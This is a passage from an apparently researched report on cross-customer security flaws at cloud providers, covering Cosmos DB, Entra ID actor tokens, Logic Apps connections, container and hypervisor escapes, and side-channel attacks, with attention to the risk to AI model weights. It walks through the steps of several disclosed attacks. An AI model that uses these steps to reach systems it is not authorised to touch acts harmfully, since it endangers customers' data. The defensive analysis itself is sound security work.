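Microsoft made notebooks much safer after ChaosDB, and a later mistake in the feature put very little customer data at risk. In October 2022 the security company Orca found that a change two months earlier had removed a login check from notebooks. Microsoft (2022) explains that an attacker would have had to guess a random 128-bit identifier during a session that lasted at most an hour. A correct guess would have given access to one customer's temporary notebooks, but not to the database. Microsoft said that 99.8 per cent of Cosmos DB customers did not use notebooks.

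CosmosEscape showed that, four years after ChaosDB, a different machine that ran customers' code could still obtain a credential covering other customers, this time all of them. If the master key already existed in 2021, Microsoft's repairs after ChaosDB either missed it or left it in place. If Microsoft introduced it later, its engineers recreated a danger that Wiz had already demonstrated. Either way, Microsoft seems to have fixed the reported route without removing the underlying weakness elsewhere in Cosmos DB.

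Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative had been running for two years when Wiz reported CosmosEscape. Microsoft has not said whether its figures for isolated credentials accounted for the master key. But because that one key could open every Cosmos DB database, a high percentage of isolated credentials is weak evidence that the remaining risk is small.

Two such flaws in Cosmos DB do not prove that it is less secure than services that researchers have examined less closely. Wiz had good reason to return to a service where it had already succeeded. In Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSpi called the flaw serious but cautioned that researchers periodically find similar flaws across cloud services.

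The 2026 repair was also more thorough than the one in 2021. Microsoft spent months eliminating the master key instead of only blocking the Gremlin route, and Wiz praised the team's work. An attacker who finds another way into the gateway should now gain much less, although customers cannot check the new design themselves.

Customers can reduce one part of the risk by turning off key-based access, which should make a copied primary key useless. Wiz did not say whether doing so would have stopped an attacker who already controlled the gateway. In October 2026 Microsoft's *Azure Cosmos DB Blog* confirmed that account keys still work wherever key-based access is enabled, and recommended identity-based access for projects that developers intend to keep.

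## Separation between customers in identity and management services

Wiz's researchers had to run their own commands on a machine that Microsoft operated before they could reach other customers' databases in Cosmos DB. Attackers can exploit some cross-tenant flaws without this step. Identity services and the control plane act on behalf of every customer, so an attacker may only have to send one of them a request that it wrongly accepts.

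### The confused deputy

Suppose a provider sells a service that draws charts from customers' files, and gives the service a credential that opens every customer's storage. When customer A asks for a chart of A's sales file, the service fetches the file and returns the chart. If customer B then asks for a chart of the same file, the service should check whether the file belongs to B. If the developers left out that check, the service fetches the file with its own credential and B gets A's figures. This happens even though B logged in as B and the storage system correctly accepted a credential that was valid for A's file.

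The chart service is a confused deputy, a privileged service tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The confused deputy problem*, in the manual for AWS's permission system, warns customers about this problem. Vectra AI's *Azure’s Hidden Operators* says that when the deputy serves many tenants, the damage can spread from one organisation to others, and that customers can often opt out only by not using the service.

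The provider could add the missing check, which would work until somebody found a request that got past it. It could instead take away the chart service's credential that opens everything and have the service fetch each file with the permissions of the customer who asked. The storage system would then refuse B even if the chart service checked nothing.

### Actor tokens in Entra ID

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could act as any user, including an administrator, in almost any organisation that used Microsoft's Entra ID for logins. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains how.

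Microsoft's own services often act for a user. When Exchange needs to fetch something from SharePoint for a user, for example, it requests an "actor token" from an old internal service. Microsoft signs this token, which allows its holder to impersonate other people. Exchange then wraps it in an outer token that names the user. The outer token is unsigned, so anyone who holds an actor token can put any name on it. One actor token is enough to impersonate anyone in a tenant to one particular service for 24 hours.

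A customer could obtain an actor token by adding a credential to the entry for Exchange in the customer's own tenant. Microsoft kept no log of issuing these tokens and could not revoke them before they expired. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules customers can set to require safeguards such as a company laptop or a second login check.

Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing an organisation's users and settings, did not check where the tokens came from, so the danger was not confined to each tenant. While preparing a conference talk, Mollema changed the tenant named in the outer token to one where he had no account. He expected a refusal but got only an error that the user did not exist there. When he supplied the ID number of a user who did exist, the interface returned the data.

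From there, an attacker could have become an administrator in four steps:

1. Look up the victim's tenant identifier, which is public.
2. Find the internal number of any user in that tenant.
3. Pose as that user and ask for a list of the Global Admins, who control the whole tenant.
4. Pose as one of them and create a new administrator account.

For the second step, an attacker could guess a user number in minutes to hours, because Microsoft had assigned the numbers in sequence. Guest accounts offered a quicker way. When an organisation invites an outsider, its directory stores the guest's user number from their home tenant. An attacker inside one tenant could read its guests' numbers, pose as those guests in their home tenants, read the numbers of the guests there, and so on, with two requests per tenant. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information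 needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first, because customers often invite its consultants as guests. Mollema showed that each step worked, but he tested them only in his own tenants, so the speed is an estimate.

An attacker with an ordinary tenant probably could not have reached the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, because those clouds have their own signing keys.

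For an AI developer on Azure, this flaw was more dangerous than the key stolen in 2023, which is not known to have given access to Azure's control plane or bulk storage. A Global Admin can grant themselves rights over everything the organisation keeps in Azure, which could include weight files. Customers had no setting that would have protected them. An attacker who created an account or changed permissions would usually have left an entry in the victim's audit log under a real administrator's name, but reading the directory left no entry.

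Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, the day he found it. Microsoft asked him the next day to stop testing, and deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July. On 6 August it stopped issuing actor tokens for the old interface to anyone using a credential like the one Mollema had added. Microsoft published a notice on 4 September, which The Stack called "bare-bones", and Mollema published the details on 17 September. Microsoft said it found no abuse in its internal records.

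As in the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft's software accepted a token with a valid signature but skipped a further check. This time, it didn't check whether the token came from the right tenant. Storm-0558 needed a stolen key to forge tokens, but an attacker exploiting this flaw could have requested a genuine actor token from Microsoft. An outsider found the flaw before Microsoft did, about 20 months after the company began its Secure Future Initiative.

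### API Connections

Azure Logic Apps is a service for automating routine work, such as copying each new order into a database. The customer sets up an "API connection" for each system that a workflow uses, and the connection stores a credential for that system. The system might be a Slack workspace, a Salesforce account, a database or an Azure Key Vault, where customers keep passwords and encryption keys.

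The connections share a gateway. When a workflow uses a connection, the gateway checks that the workflow is on that connection's access list and then swaps the workflow's token for the stored credential. This design is sound, but Azure Resource Manager, the entry point to Azure's control plane, could also call the gateway, and its token worked for every customer's connections.

*Azure's Weakest Link* (Gulbrandsrud, 2025) describes how a customer could misuse that token. An undocumented function let customers have Resource Manager send a request through one of their own connections. The customer supplied the end of the request's address, and Resource Manager added the part identifying the customer's connection before it. Such addresses can include an instruction to go up one level, as in a computer's folders, and by repeating it a customer could move out of their own connection and into another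 customer's. The gateway carried out the request because it came from Resource Manager.

Haakon Gulbrandsrud of the security company Binary Security used this to read a secret from a key vault in a different tenant. An attacker could have done anything the victim's stored credential allowed, which Gulbrandsrud expected to include administrator rights in most cases. The attacker needed the identifier of the victim's connection. These identifiers are not secret and appear in software build logs and on public forums, but Gulbrandsrud found no reliable way to look one up. This made a chosen victim harder to attack than with actor tokens, and organisations without API connections were not exposed.

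Gulbrandsrud reported the flaw on 7 April 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in three days, fixed it about a week after the report, and paid a $40,000 bounty. After the details came out in August, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) advised organisations to review and replace the secrets in any key vault linked to an API connection.

Microsoft's fix was a filter that rejected addresses containing the "go up one level" instruction, including some disguised forms of it. Gulbrandsrud thought people could probably get around the filter and encouraged them to try.

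Gulbrandsrud (2026) recounts renting a dedicated Logic Apps machine and finding on it what appeared to be the relevant Microsoft code, including the filter. The code also contained three more undocumented functions, which the filter did not cover. He used one of them to add a record to a database in another tenant. He reported only that function, hoping that Microsoft would leave the other two unfixed and that he could then collect bounties for them, but Microsoft blocked all three.

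This repair was broader than the previous one, but Gulbrandsrud saw no sign that Microsoft had reduced Resource Manager's rights. He then looked for a flaw in how workflows create their connections. He earned a total of $200,000 for the flaws in his October 2026 article, each of which gave an attacker the same control over other customers' connections. He concluded that only layers of input checks were preventing exploitation. Microsoft may have made changes he couldn't see, but if it had removed the excess rights after his first report, his continued success would be hard to explain.

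### Stolen credentials in November 2026

The shared gateway runs on Azure API Management, a product that customers also rent. In November 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in its older "Classic" versions. The flaw appears to be unrelated to Gulbrandsrud's findings, but the victims were real organisations rather than a researcher's test accounts.

CESNET's *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management* reports that an attacker could carry out administrative operations on a customer's gateway, including managing its secrets, without logging in. Such gateways often hold credentials for the systems behind them. The Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi were among those affected. Antoniuk (2026), in *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms*, reports that Equinor detected an attack on 17 November, a day before Microsoft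 identified the flaw. Norway's National Security Authority credits Equinor with a key role in finding the flaw, according to the same article. Both companies said they had no indication that the attackers had taken data.

Microsoft closed the route on 19 November. It first warned customers privately, and CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Microsoft Azure* (2026) dates Microsoft's public bulletin to 3 December. The repair did not cancel credentials that attackers had already copied, so customers had to replace those themselves. Zorz's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (2026) reports that the Norwegian authority told everyone using the product to assume their secrets were compromised.

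Microsoft said the flaw affected customers who had not set up the recommended network restrictions, or who kept secrets in the gateway instead of in Key Vault. Under the shared responsibility model, customers bear some of the blame, but most of it belongs to Microsoft, because a management interface should not accept commands from unauthorized users however the customer has set up the network. Using Key Vault did not fully protect customers either, since CESNET tells those with exposed gateways to also replace the Key Vault secrets that the gateway used.

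Two other Azure services had similar flaws. Azure Automation runs customers' scripts and gives them an identity for logging in to other services. *Microsoft Researcher Reveals How Three Chained Azure Flaws Enabled Cross-Tenant Identity Takeover* (Witts, 2026) describes how an attacker could have taken over the identity of any customer's account there. One of Microsoft's own researchers found the problem. Azure SRE Agent is an AI system that diagnoses faults in a customer's cloud. According to Spcnet.it's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), a user from any Entra ID tenant could watch another customer's commands and credentials live.

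### AWS, Oracle and Google

AWS AppSync helps developers build interfaces to their data. A customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions, and marks it as one that AppSync may use. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) shows how AppSync could be a deputy for the wrong customer. AppSync was supposed to reject a role from a different AWS account. But the check recognised the field containing the role's name only if its capital letters were in the usual places, while the rest of the service accepted any mixture of capitals. Writing the field's name in lower case was enough to skip the check. (One of the Azure Automation flaws was also a check that depended on capital letters.)

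An attacker who knew the identifier of a role that trusted AppSync, in any AWS account, could then use that role to do anything it permitted. Datadog Security Labs give the example of an events company whose role can read and change its database of meetings. An intruder who tricks an employee into giving up a password could find the role's identifier in internal documents and use it to copy the entire database from a separate AWS account. The company's logs would show only that AppSync had used the role, which it does every day.

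Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022 and AWS fixed it five days later. AWS (2022) said it had searched its logs back to the launch of the service and found that only the researcher's accounts were involved. This is a stronger assurance than a search of recent logs would give, but it too comes only from the provider.

The security company Orca had described a deeper flaw in AWS Glue, a service for moving and reorganising data, in January 2022. Its researchers used a Glue feature to obtain credentials for the service's own internal account, and a misconfiguration there gave them administrator rights over the service's resources in a region. Glue customers have roles that trust Glue, so the researchers could have used those roles to enter customers' accounts. AWS fixed this within days as well. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* treats flaws in a component that the provider runs for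 everybody as worse than flaws that let one customer reach another. The AppSync flaw let an attacker into one chosen role at a time, whereas the Glue flaw gave the researchers control of the service itself.

The flaw in Oracle's cloud was much simpler. In 2022 Wiz found that anyone who knew the identifier of another customer's disk volume could attach it to their own virtual machine, because Oracle did not check whether they had permission. The flaw, which Wiz named AttachMe, let an attacker read and alter everything on the volume. It affected volumes that were not in use or that the owner had set up for sharing, and the attacker's machine had to be in the same group of data centres as the volume. A developer that had left a copy of its weights on an unused volume would have been exposed without making any mistake. Oracle fixed the flaw within a day of Wiz's report.

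ConfusedFunction, a flaw that Tenable reported in Google Cloud in 2024, gave access only within a single customer's project. When a customer deploys a small program called a cloud function, Google runs a build process for it, and that process used an account with broad permissions. An employee or intruder who was allowed only to deploy functions could use the build account's permissions to reach the project's stored files and other resources. The flaw is an example of how a service acting on a user's behalf can let that user bypass the divisions a company sets up among its own staff, but it provides little evidence about how well Google separates its customers.

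### Correcting the check or removing the authority

All these providers fixed the reported vulnerability quickly, most within about a week. A quick fix matters to customers who are exposed, but it is a poor guide to how safe they are afterwards, which depends on what an attacker would gain from the next mistake of the same kind.

| Service | What the provider changed | Excess authority afterwards |
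|---|---|---|
| Azure API Connections | Filtered addresses, then blocked functions | Apparently still rights over all connections |
| Entra ID actor tokens | Added the tenant check, and restricted who could get tokens for the old interface | Microsoft's own services could still use actor tokens |
| AWS AppSync | Corrected the check on roles | AppSync could still use any role that trusted it |
| Google's build accounts | Gave new accounts fewer permissions | Existing accounts kept theirs |
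| AWS Amplify | Blocked use of the unsafe roles from other accounts | Removed for other accounts |

AWS's fix for Amplify, a toolkit for building apps, is the clearest example of a structural repair. Some versions of the toolkit from 2018 and 2019 created roles that anyone could use. Datadog Security Labs reported this in January 2024, and AWS corrected the toolkit the same day. The correction did not fix roles that already existed in customers' accounts, so AWS also changed the central service that issues temporary credentials. That service now blocks other accounts from using those roles, which protects even customers who never hear of the problem.

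Removing a service's authority is not always possible. AppSync, for example, has to use customers' roles to provide its service. The remaining option is to have a separate system confirm which customer the service is acting for. AWS recommends that customers add a condition to their permissions that limits which resources a service may act for, but they have to know about it and add it themselves. For API Connections, Microsoft could require Resource Manager to prove to the gateway which customer sent each request, as workflows already have to.

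Such changes are slow and can break things customers rely on. Google left the older build accounts unchanged so that existing deployments would keep working, and Microsoft took about eight months to remove the master key behind CosmosEscape. A quick filter is therefore reasonable in the first week, but it is much harder to defend a year and a half later, after the same researcher has bypassed it and collected further bounties.

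Microsoft's response to the actor tokens falls between the two kinds of repair. Customers can no longer obtain the tokens that Mollema used, so another missing check in the old interface should be much harder to exploit. But Mollema argues that Microsoft should never have created tokens with so few safeguards, and a single leaked one could still expose a whole tenant's data. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it was removing such practices from its systems. When Mollema published his findings that September, Microsoft had not said how many of its services still depended on these practices.

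## Escapes from containers and virtual machines

Wiz's researchers escaped from their container at Google Cloud SQL but were still inside a virtual machine. If they had also escaped from the virtual machine, they would have reached Google's physical server and controlled whatever other customers were running there. Providers plan for container escapes and depend on virtual machines to contain them.

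### What neighbours share

Containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A program in a container must go through the kernel to open a file or send data. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of request, and a mistake in handling any of them may give one customer control of the whole machine. For this reason, *Making Containers More Isolated*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes traditional containers as "not truly sandboxed".

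Each virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a customer who compromises that kernel gains control of only their own machine. Customers on the same server still share the hypervisor and the hardware. A hypervisor does much less than a kernel. It allocates memory and processor time and emulates a few devices, such as a disk and a network card, so there are fewer places for a mistake.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* offer rough evidence that containers are easier to escape than virtual machines. Between 14 March and 14 May 2026, Google published 14 notices about Linux kernel flaws that could let a program gain extra privileges on machines that run containers. Between mid-February and early August, it published two about escapes from KVM, the Linux hypervisor that Google Cloud uses. The counts partly reflect where researchers look, and some of the 14 flaws might not have allowed an escape.

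One of the 14 notices concerned Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017. The flaw caused particular trouble for companies whose business is running strangers' code. Daytona (2026), which rents out isolated environments for running AI-written code, stopped accepting new customers until it had patched all its machines, so that no attacker could open an account to exploit the flaw. It also replaced its machines' credentials as a precaution.

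Hyperscalers often avoid depending on a shared kernel by putting each customer's containers inside a virtual machine. AWS developed a stripped-down virtual machine called Firecracker for this purpose. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in the "jailer", a companion program that restricts each of these machines in case a customer escapes from it. The flaw could allow someone to overwrite files on the host.

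### Azurescape

Azure Container Instances runs customers' containers for them, so that they need not manage any servers. In 2021 Microsoft kept many customers in shared clusters, which are groups of machines under common management, but gave each customer a separate virtual machine within the cluster. Yuval Avrahami of Unit 42 found a way from his own container to everyone else's:

1. He escaped from his container to the virtual machine around it, using a well-known flaw from 2019. Cado Security's *Quick Recap* notes that this worked because Azure was running its containers with software released on 1 October 2016.
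2. From there he could watch the instructions that the cluster's management software sent to his machine. When a customer asked to run a command in a container, a Microsoft service passed on the request along with the service's own token.
3. That token allowed its holder to run commands in any container in the cluster, including the one that managed the cluster.

Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes what it calls the first cross-account container takeover in the public cloud. An attacker could have run code in other customers' containers and stolen their secrets and software.

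Avrahami bypassed the virtual machine barrier that Microsoft relied on, without breaking it, by using a credential that should not have been within his reach. Wiz did much the same in Cosmos DB that summer. Microsoft had not updated the container software for nearly five years, which is harder to excuse than the original flaw because a fix had been public for more than two years.

According to TechTarget, Microsoft notified customers whose containers ran on the same clusters as the researchers' and advised them to revoke privileged credentials deployed before 31 August. Unit 42 had seen no evidence of exploitation. But an attacker who found the flaw earlier might have been in a different cluster, where customers received no warning.

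### NVIDIA's container toolkit

AI companies commonly package a model in a container and run it on machines with NVIDIA chips. The container needs a program called the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to access the chips. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host to provide this access, even though a stranger may have built the container.

In September 2024 NVIDIA patched a flaw in its Container Toolkit that Wiz had reported. The toolkit checked a file location and used it a moment later, and a malicious container could change what was there in between. The attacker could then see the host's entire file system from inside the container. The patch was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025.

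Wiz announced a separate flaw in July 2025 and named it NVIDIAScape. The toolkit started a privileged helper program using settings from the container, so an attacker could choose settings that made the helper load the attacker's code. Wiz built such a container with only three lines of instructions.

These flaws are more relevant to model weights than most escapes are. If a service let customers bring their own containers, and only containers separated customers sharing a machine, an attacker could have reached every model stored on that machine. If each customer has their own virtual machine, the attacker only gains control of one they were already renting. A developer that runs only its own containers on its own machines faces much less risk, unless someone gets a malicious container into its software supply chain.

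### Data that earlier customers leave behind

A customer's data can also be exposed to others who use the same machine later. Cloudflare, a smaller cloud company best known for protecting websites, rents out containers on shared servers. In September 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security company Accomplish reported that a paying customer could read data that other customers' deleted containers had left on the disks. Cloudflare (2026) published an account of the flaw later that month.

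The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) explains how the flaw worked. Cloudflare's servers allocated disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks, and when a customer deleted a container, its blocks went back into a pool shared by all customers. Linux normally wipes a block before reallocating it, but Cloudflare's servers had that setting turned off. When the researchers wrote four kilobytes to a newly allocated block and read the whole block back, the other 60 kilobytes still held another customer's data.

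The researchers found leftover material in 18 of 24 attempts, and on 20 of 22 physical machines across four continents. The material included complete small databases, browser profiles and files of credentials. To avoid reading other people's data, they had their software report only counts and file formats.

An attacker could not choose whose data came back, so the flaw would have been a poor way to steal a whole model. But a password or an access key fits easily into 60 kilobytes and is useful by itself.

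Cloudflare turned the wiping back on, and by 14 September the researchers' method no longer worked. That didn't clean blocks that running containers already held, or copies in each server's cache, so Cloudflare also retired every running container's disk and emptied the caches. It finished on 19 September and disclosed the flaw five days later. Cloudflare searched the disk records it had kept and found only authorised tests, but it did not say how far back those records went or when the unsafe setting was introduced. Accomplish says the flaw also affected Cloudflare's Browser Run service, but Cloudflare doesn't mention this in its account.

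A similar problem soon appeared in Cloudflare's AI service. While a language model writes a reply, the server stores intermediate results for the text so far in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them for each new word. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports that a wrong configuration triggered a bug in SGLang, a program for running models, and exposed parts of this cache across requests. The cache holds traces of users' conversations, not the model's weights. The exposure did not require an escape from a container or virtual machine, because the same running program was serving all the requests.

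### Escapes from virtual machines

In autumn 2014 AWS and the hosting company Rackspace rebooted many of their servers at short notice to fix a flaw in Xen, the hypervisor that AWS then used. According to ITPro's *Xen lifts lid on virtual machine security bug*, a customer with high privileges inside a virtual machine could crash the host or read memory that might not belong to them. Each read could return only about three kilobytes. AWS said the reboots affected less than a tenth of its fleet. It finished them before the Xen developers published details of the flaw.

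The next alarm, in May 2015, was over Venom, a flaw in the virtual floppy disk drive of QEMU, a program that imitates hardware for virtual machines. AWS said there was "no risk to AWS customer data or instances", which customers could not verify for themselves. Darrow (2015), in *Amazon says its cloud not bitten by Venom flaw*, called the statement strong but short on detail.

Old emulated hardware has caused several escapes. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a research survey, gives QEMU's emulated graphics card and network card as examples. AWS and Google have since written their own replacements for QEMU that emulate fewer devices. This removes many possible flaws, but the replacements still depend on KVM.

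The most serious recent flaw, Januscape, was in KVM itself. Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found it, and it had been in Linux since August 2010. KVM keeps track of a virtual machine's memory in private tables, which it reuses when it can. The Hacker News (2026) explains that KVM chose a table to reuse by its memory address, without checking its type. Using the wrong type corrupted KVM's records. This usually crashed the host and every customer's virtual machine on it. Occasionally, KVM wrote to memory it had already freed, and Kim says he has an unreleased exploit that uses this to take full control of the host.

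The attacker needed full control of their own virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have, and a host that supported nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside a virtual machine). The victim did not have to be using nested virtualization. Google Cloud warned that any virtual machine on an Intel-based server that supported it was potentially exposed.

Kim submitted the exploit to kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for flaws in KVM, and Google paid $250,000, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The Linux developers fixed the flaw with a one-line change on 19 June. Linux's source code is public, so a skilled reader could have identified the flaw from that day. Google announced on 6 July that it was patching its servers worldwide. It could do so without restarting customers' machines, an improvement on the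 reboots of 2014. Google may also have protected some servers earlier, since Kim had submitted the exploit to its own programme.

Januscape was one of several such flaws in 2026. Linux developers had fixed a related one in the same old part of KVM in May, and in June Kim published an escape called ITScape for machines with Arm processors. GajShield, a security vendor, also traces a later flaw, Zapscape, to KVM's handling of memory. Google had patched its servers against Zapscape by 7 August. Three flaws in one neglected part of KVM within about three months suggest that there may be more. A provider could protect itself by switching off nested virtualization, but some customers rent machines to use that feature.

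AI is making such flaws easier to find. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a break-out from QEMU that the security company Calif published in April as part of a month of bugs discovered by AI. Calif's researchers paired frontier models with human experts. Providers can use the same models on their own code, with the advantage that they can patch what they find. But attackers need only one flaw that the providers missed, and Januscape had gone unnoticed for nearly 16 years in code that anybody could read.

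### Reading a neighbour's memory through the processor

A customer can sometimes learn what is in another customer's memory without escaping. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and carrying them out early, which is called speculative execution. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays briefly in the cache, a small and very fast memory. A program can work out what is in the cache by timing its own memory accesses. Researchers call such indirect routes side channels, and the best-known attacks of this kind are called Spectre.

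One flaw of this family, L1TF, affects older Intel processors. It lets a customer make the processor speculatively read any physical address on the host whose data is already in the cache closest to the processor core. Because providers could not repair the chips, they emptied this cache at certain moments and stopped different customers from using the same core at the same time, so that an attacker should never find another customer's data there.

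*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) got past these defences by making the hypervisor fetch the data. KVM contains many places where it checks that a number is within the length of a list and then looks up that entry. By repeatedly sending valid numbers, an attacker can train the processor to expect that the check will pass. The attacker then sends an enormous number, and the processor speculatively fetches memory from far beyond the end of the list before the check fails. The fetch alone doesn't give the attacker the data, but it leaves the data in the cache, where the attacker can read it using L1TF.

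The attack needs two of the attacker's programs to run on one core at the same time, one calling the hypervisor while the other reads the cache. The providers' rule against mixing customers on a core helped the attacker, because it reliably gave the attacker's virtual machine a whole core where it could run both programs.

The researchers rented servers from Google Cloud (type N1) and AWS (type C5) as ordinary customers, with both companies' permission and no inside information. To avoid exposing other customers' data, they rented whole machines and attacked only their own virtual machines. They could read about one byte a second. About 95 per cent of the bytes were correct at AWS and on their own test server. At Google, a defence that the company would not describe reduced this to about half, so the attack had to check its results as it ran.

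A server can have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so most of the work was finding the right few hundred bytes. The researchers followed the host's records from their virtual machine to the victim's, and from there to a web server's private key. At Google, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. Reading the key accounted for only about 24 minutes of that average. Ten more attempts on a very busy machine all succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

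At AWS, the same method revealed that the victims existed but none of their data. AWS keeps customers' memory out of the range its hypervisor can address, so an attacker cannot train the processor to fetch it by mistake. Google had tried in 2020 to remove the risky list look-ups from KVM one by one, but within a few hours of reading the code, the researchers found one it had missed. The same team tested both clouds with the same attack, so the results are good evidence that AWS's design was better than Google's on this point. The team did not check whether customers' data could leak from elsewhere at AWS, such as memory used for sending and receiving.

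Google agreed that the attack posed a direct threat to its customers. It paid more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. It also introduced a broader defence on the affected servers that keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's normal reach. Both companies installed the researchers' fix for the look-up.

A team at ETH Zurich published another attack, VMScape, in September 2025. It reads the memory of the QEMU program that serves the attacker's own virtual machine, and works on many AMD processors and some older Intel ones. That memory can contain the provider's secrets, such as a disk encryption key. VMScape leaked 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. The team tested it on a standard set-up of QEMU and KVM, and did not attack a hyperscaler. Linux developers responded with a patch that clears the processor's record of past guesses before the processor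 switches from a virtual machine back to QEMU. The patch slows most work by about 1 per cent.

At these speeds, the time needed to read a secret depends heavily on its size. The times below exclude the search for it and assume that every byte is read correctly.

| What the attacker reads | Size | At 1 byte a second (*Rain*) | At 32 bytes a second (VMScape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 32 seconds | 1 second |
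| A web server's private key | 256 bytes | About 4 minutes | 8 seconds |
| A small database | 1 gigabyte | 32 years | 1 year |
| A trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 32,000 years | 990 years |

An attacker would need a leak about 12,000 times faster than VMScape to copy a terabyte within a month. A thousand attackers reading different parts could finish in about a year, but each would need to be on a machine that had the right part in its memory. Also, while a model is running, most of its weights are in the AI chips' own memory, which these attacks do not read.

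The danger to weights is therefore indirect. If the leaked key opens the storage service, the thief can download the same terabyte in minutes.

Side channels are a greater problem when customers share a process as well as a machine. Cloudflare's Workers service runs small programs from many customers in a single process, with no containers between them, so that the programs start quickly. Cloudflare had removed precise clocks and other tools that Spectre attacks usually need, but eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that researchers still leaked a login token from a Worker.

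### Renting the whole machine

A customer can pay to be the only one on a physical server. AWS and Google told Hertogh and colleagues that such servers use the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in whose virtual machines run on them. They therefore have the same flaws, but other customers can't run virtual machines there to exploit them. An intruder who has broken into one of the customer's less important virtual machines could still attack the others on that server.

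A dedicated machine would not have stopped the last step of Azurescape, which used a management credential that worked across the cluster. Dedicated hardware also does not guarantee that the provider wipes the disks before another customer uses them.

Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory, which should limit the damage if someone takes over the host, but it has flaws as well. In April and May 2026, Google Cloud published three notices about vulnerabilities in AMD firmware that a malicious hypervisor could have used to interfere with protected virtual machines. Two of the notices were about vulnerabilities that put the secrecy of the machines' data at risk.

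### Evidence of real attacks

In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws in VMware's ESXi hypervisor that attackers were already exploiting to escape from a virtual machine to the host. Companies mostly run ESXi on their own servers, although large cloud providers also sell VMware hosting.

Nobody has publicly shown that criminals or a state used Azurescape, Januscape, Zapscape or the *Rain* attack against a hyperscaler's customers. Google said it had observed no exploitation of Januscape or Zapscape, and in July 2026 UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* listed no known attacks using Januscape. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that Januscape has not been widely used, because a failed attempt usually crashes the host and a provider would notice a run of unexplained crashes.

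The lack of known side-channel attacks is very weak evidence that none have happened. Hertogh and colleagues experimented on the two companies' production servers for several months, and both companies said their monitoring never detected the attack, even though Google had been watching for certain L1TF attacks since 2018.

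## State intrusions into Google and the redesign that followed

Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, and by early 2013 American and British intelligence agencies were copying traffic between its data centres. Google has since rebuilt much of its internal security. A breach is evidence about the provider's systems at the time. How much these intrusions should count against Google today therefore depends on whether the new design closes the routes the intruders used, and on how much of that outsiders can check.

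### Operation Aurora

Google detected the first intrusion in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it four weeks later. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) describes a sophisticated attack from China on the company's infrastructure, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora.

In an extract kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google said that one of the attackers' main goals was apparently to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that it believed they had failed. *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says* (Prince, 2010) reports that they reached two accounts and took limited account information. Google also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the mail of dozens of other advocates for human rights in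 China, but not through a breach at Google.

Google did not say what the stolen intellectual property was. In April 2010 the New York Times published a fuller account from an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation. The version in the Deccan Herald describes a raid that took less than two days:

1. A Google employee in China clicked a link in an instant message, and the website it led to gave the intruders control of the employee's computer.
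2. From there they reached the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California. They seemed to know the developers' names already, and may have found them in Google's internal staff directory.
3. They took control of the repository where the developers kept their code.
4. They copied the source code of Gaia, the system that lets people log in once and use nearly all of Google's services. They sent it to machines at the hosting company Rackspace, which knew nothing about it. Nobody has said where it went next.

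Google declined to comment on these details, so the sequence depends on one anonymous source. Other evidence fits it fairly well. *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others* (Dissent, 2010) relays the journalist Kim Zetter's account that the attackers got in through a flaw in Internet Explorer, which would explain how a single click was enough. Google also told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group was interested in login source code, which fits the source's account, though the Board doesn't say what the group took from Google.

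Losing source code is less serious than losing a signing key, because a thief can't forge a login with the code alone. The thief can still search the code for mistakes at leisure. Experts quoted in the article also worried that the intruders had meant to add a back door to Gaia and have Google install it in its data centres, though the experts thought this would have been remarkably difficult once Google knew of the theft.

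The Washington Post reported a second loss only in 2013. Current and former officials said the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about US surveillance orders (The Japan Times, 2013). The orders could have shown China which of its agents in the United States were under investigation, though it is unclear how much the hackers learned. A provider evidently holds valuable records about its customers as well as the customers' own files, and an attacker may want those records more.

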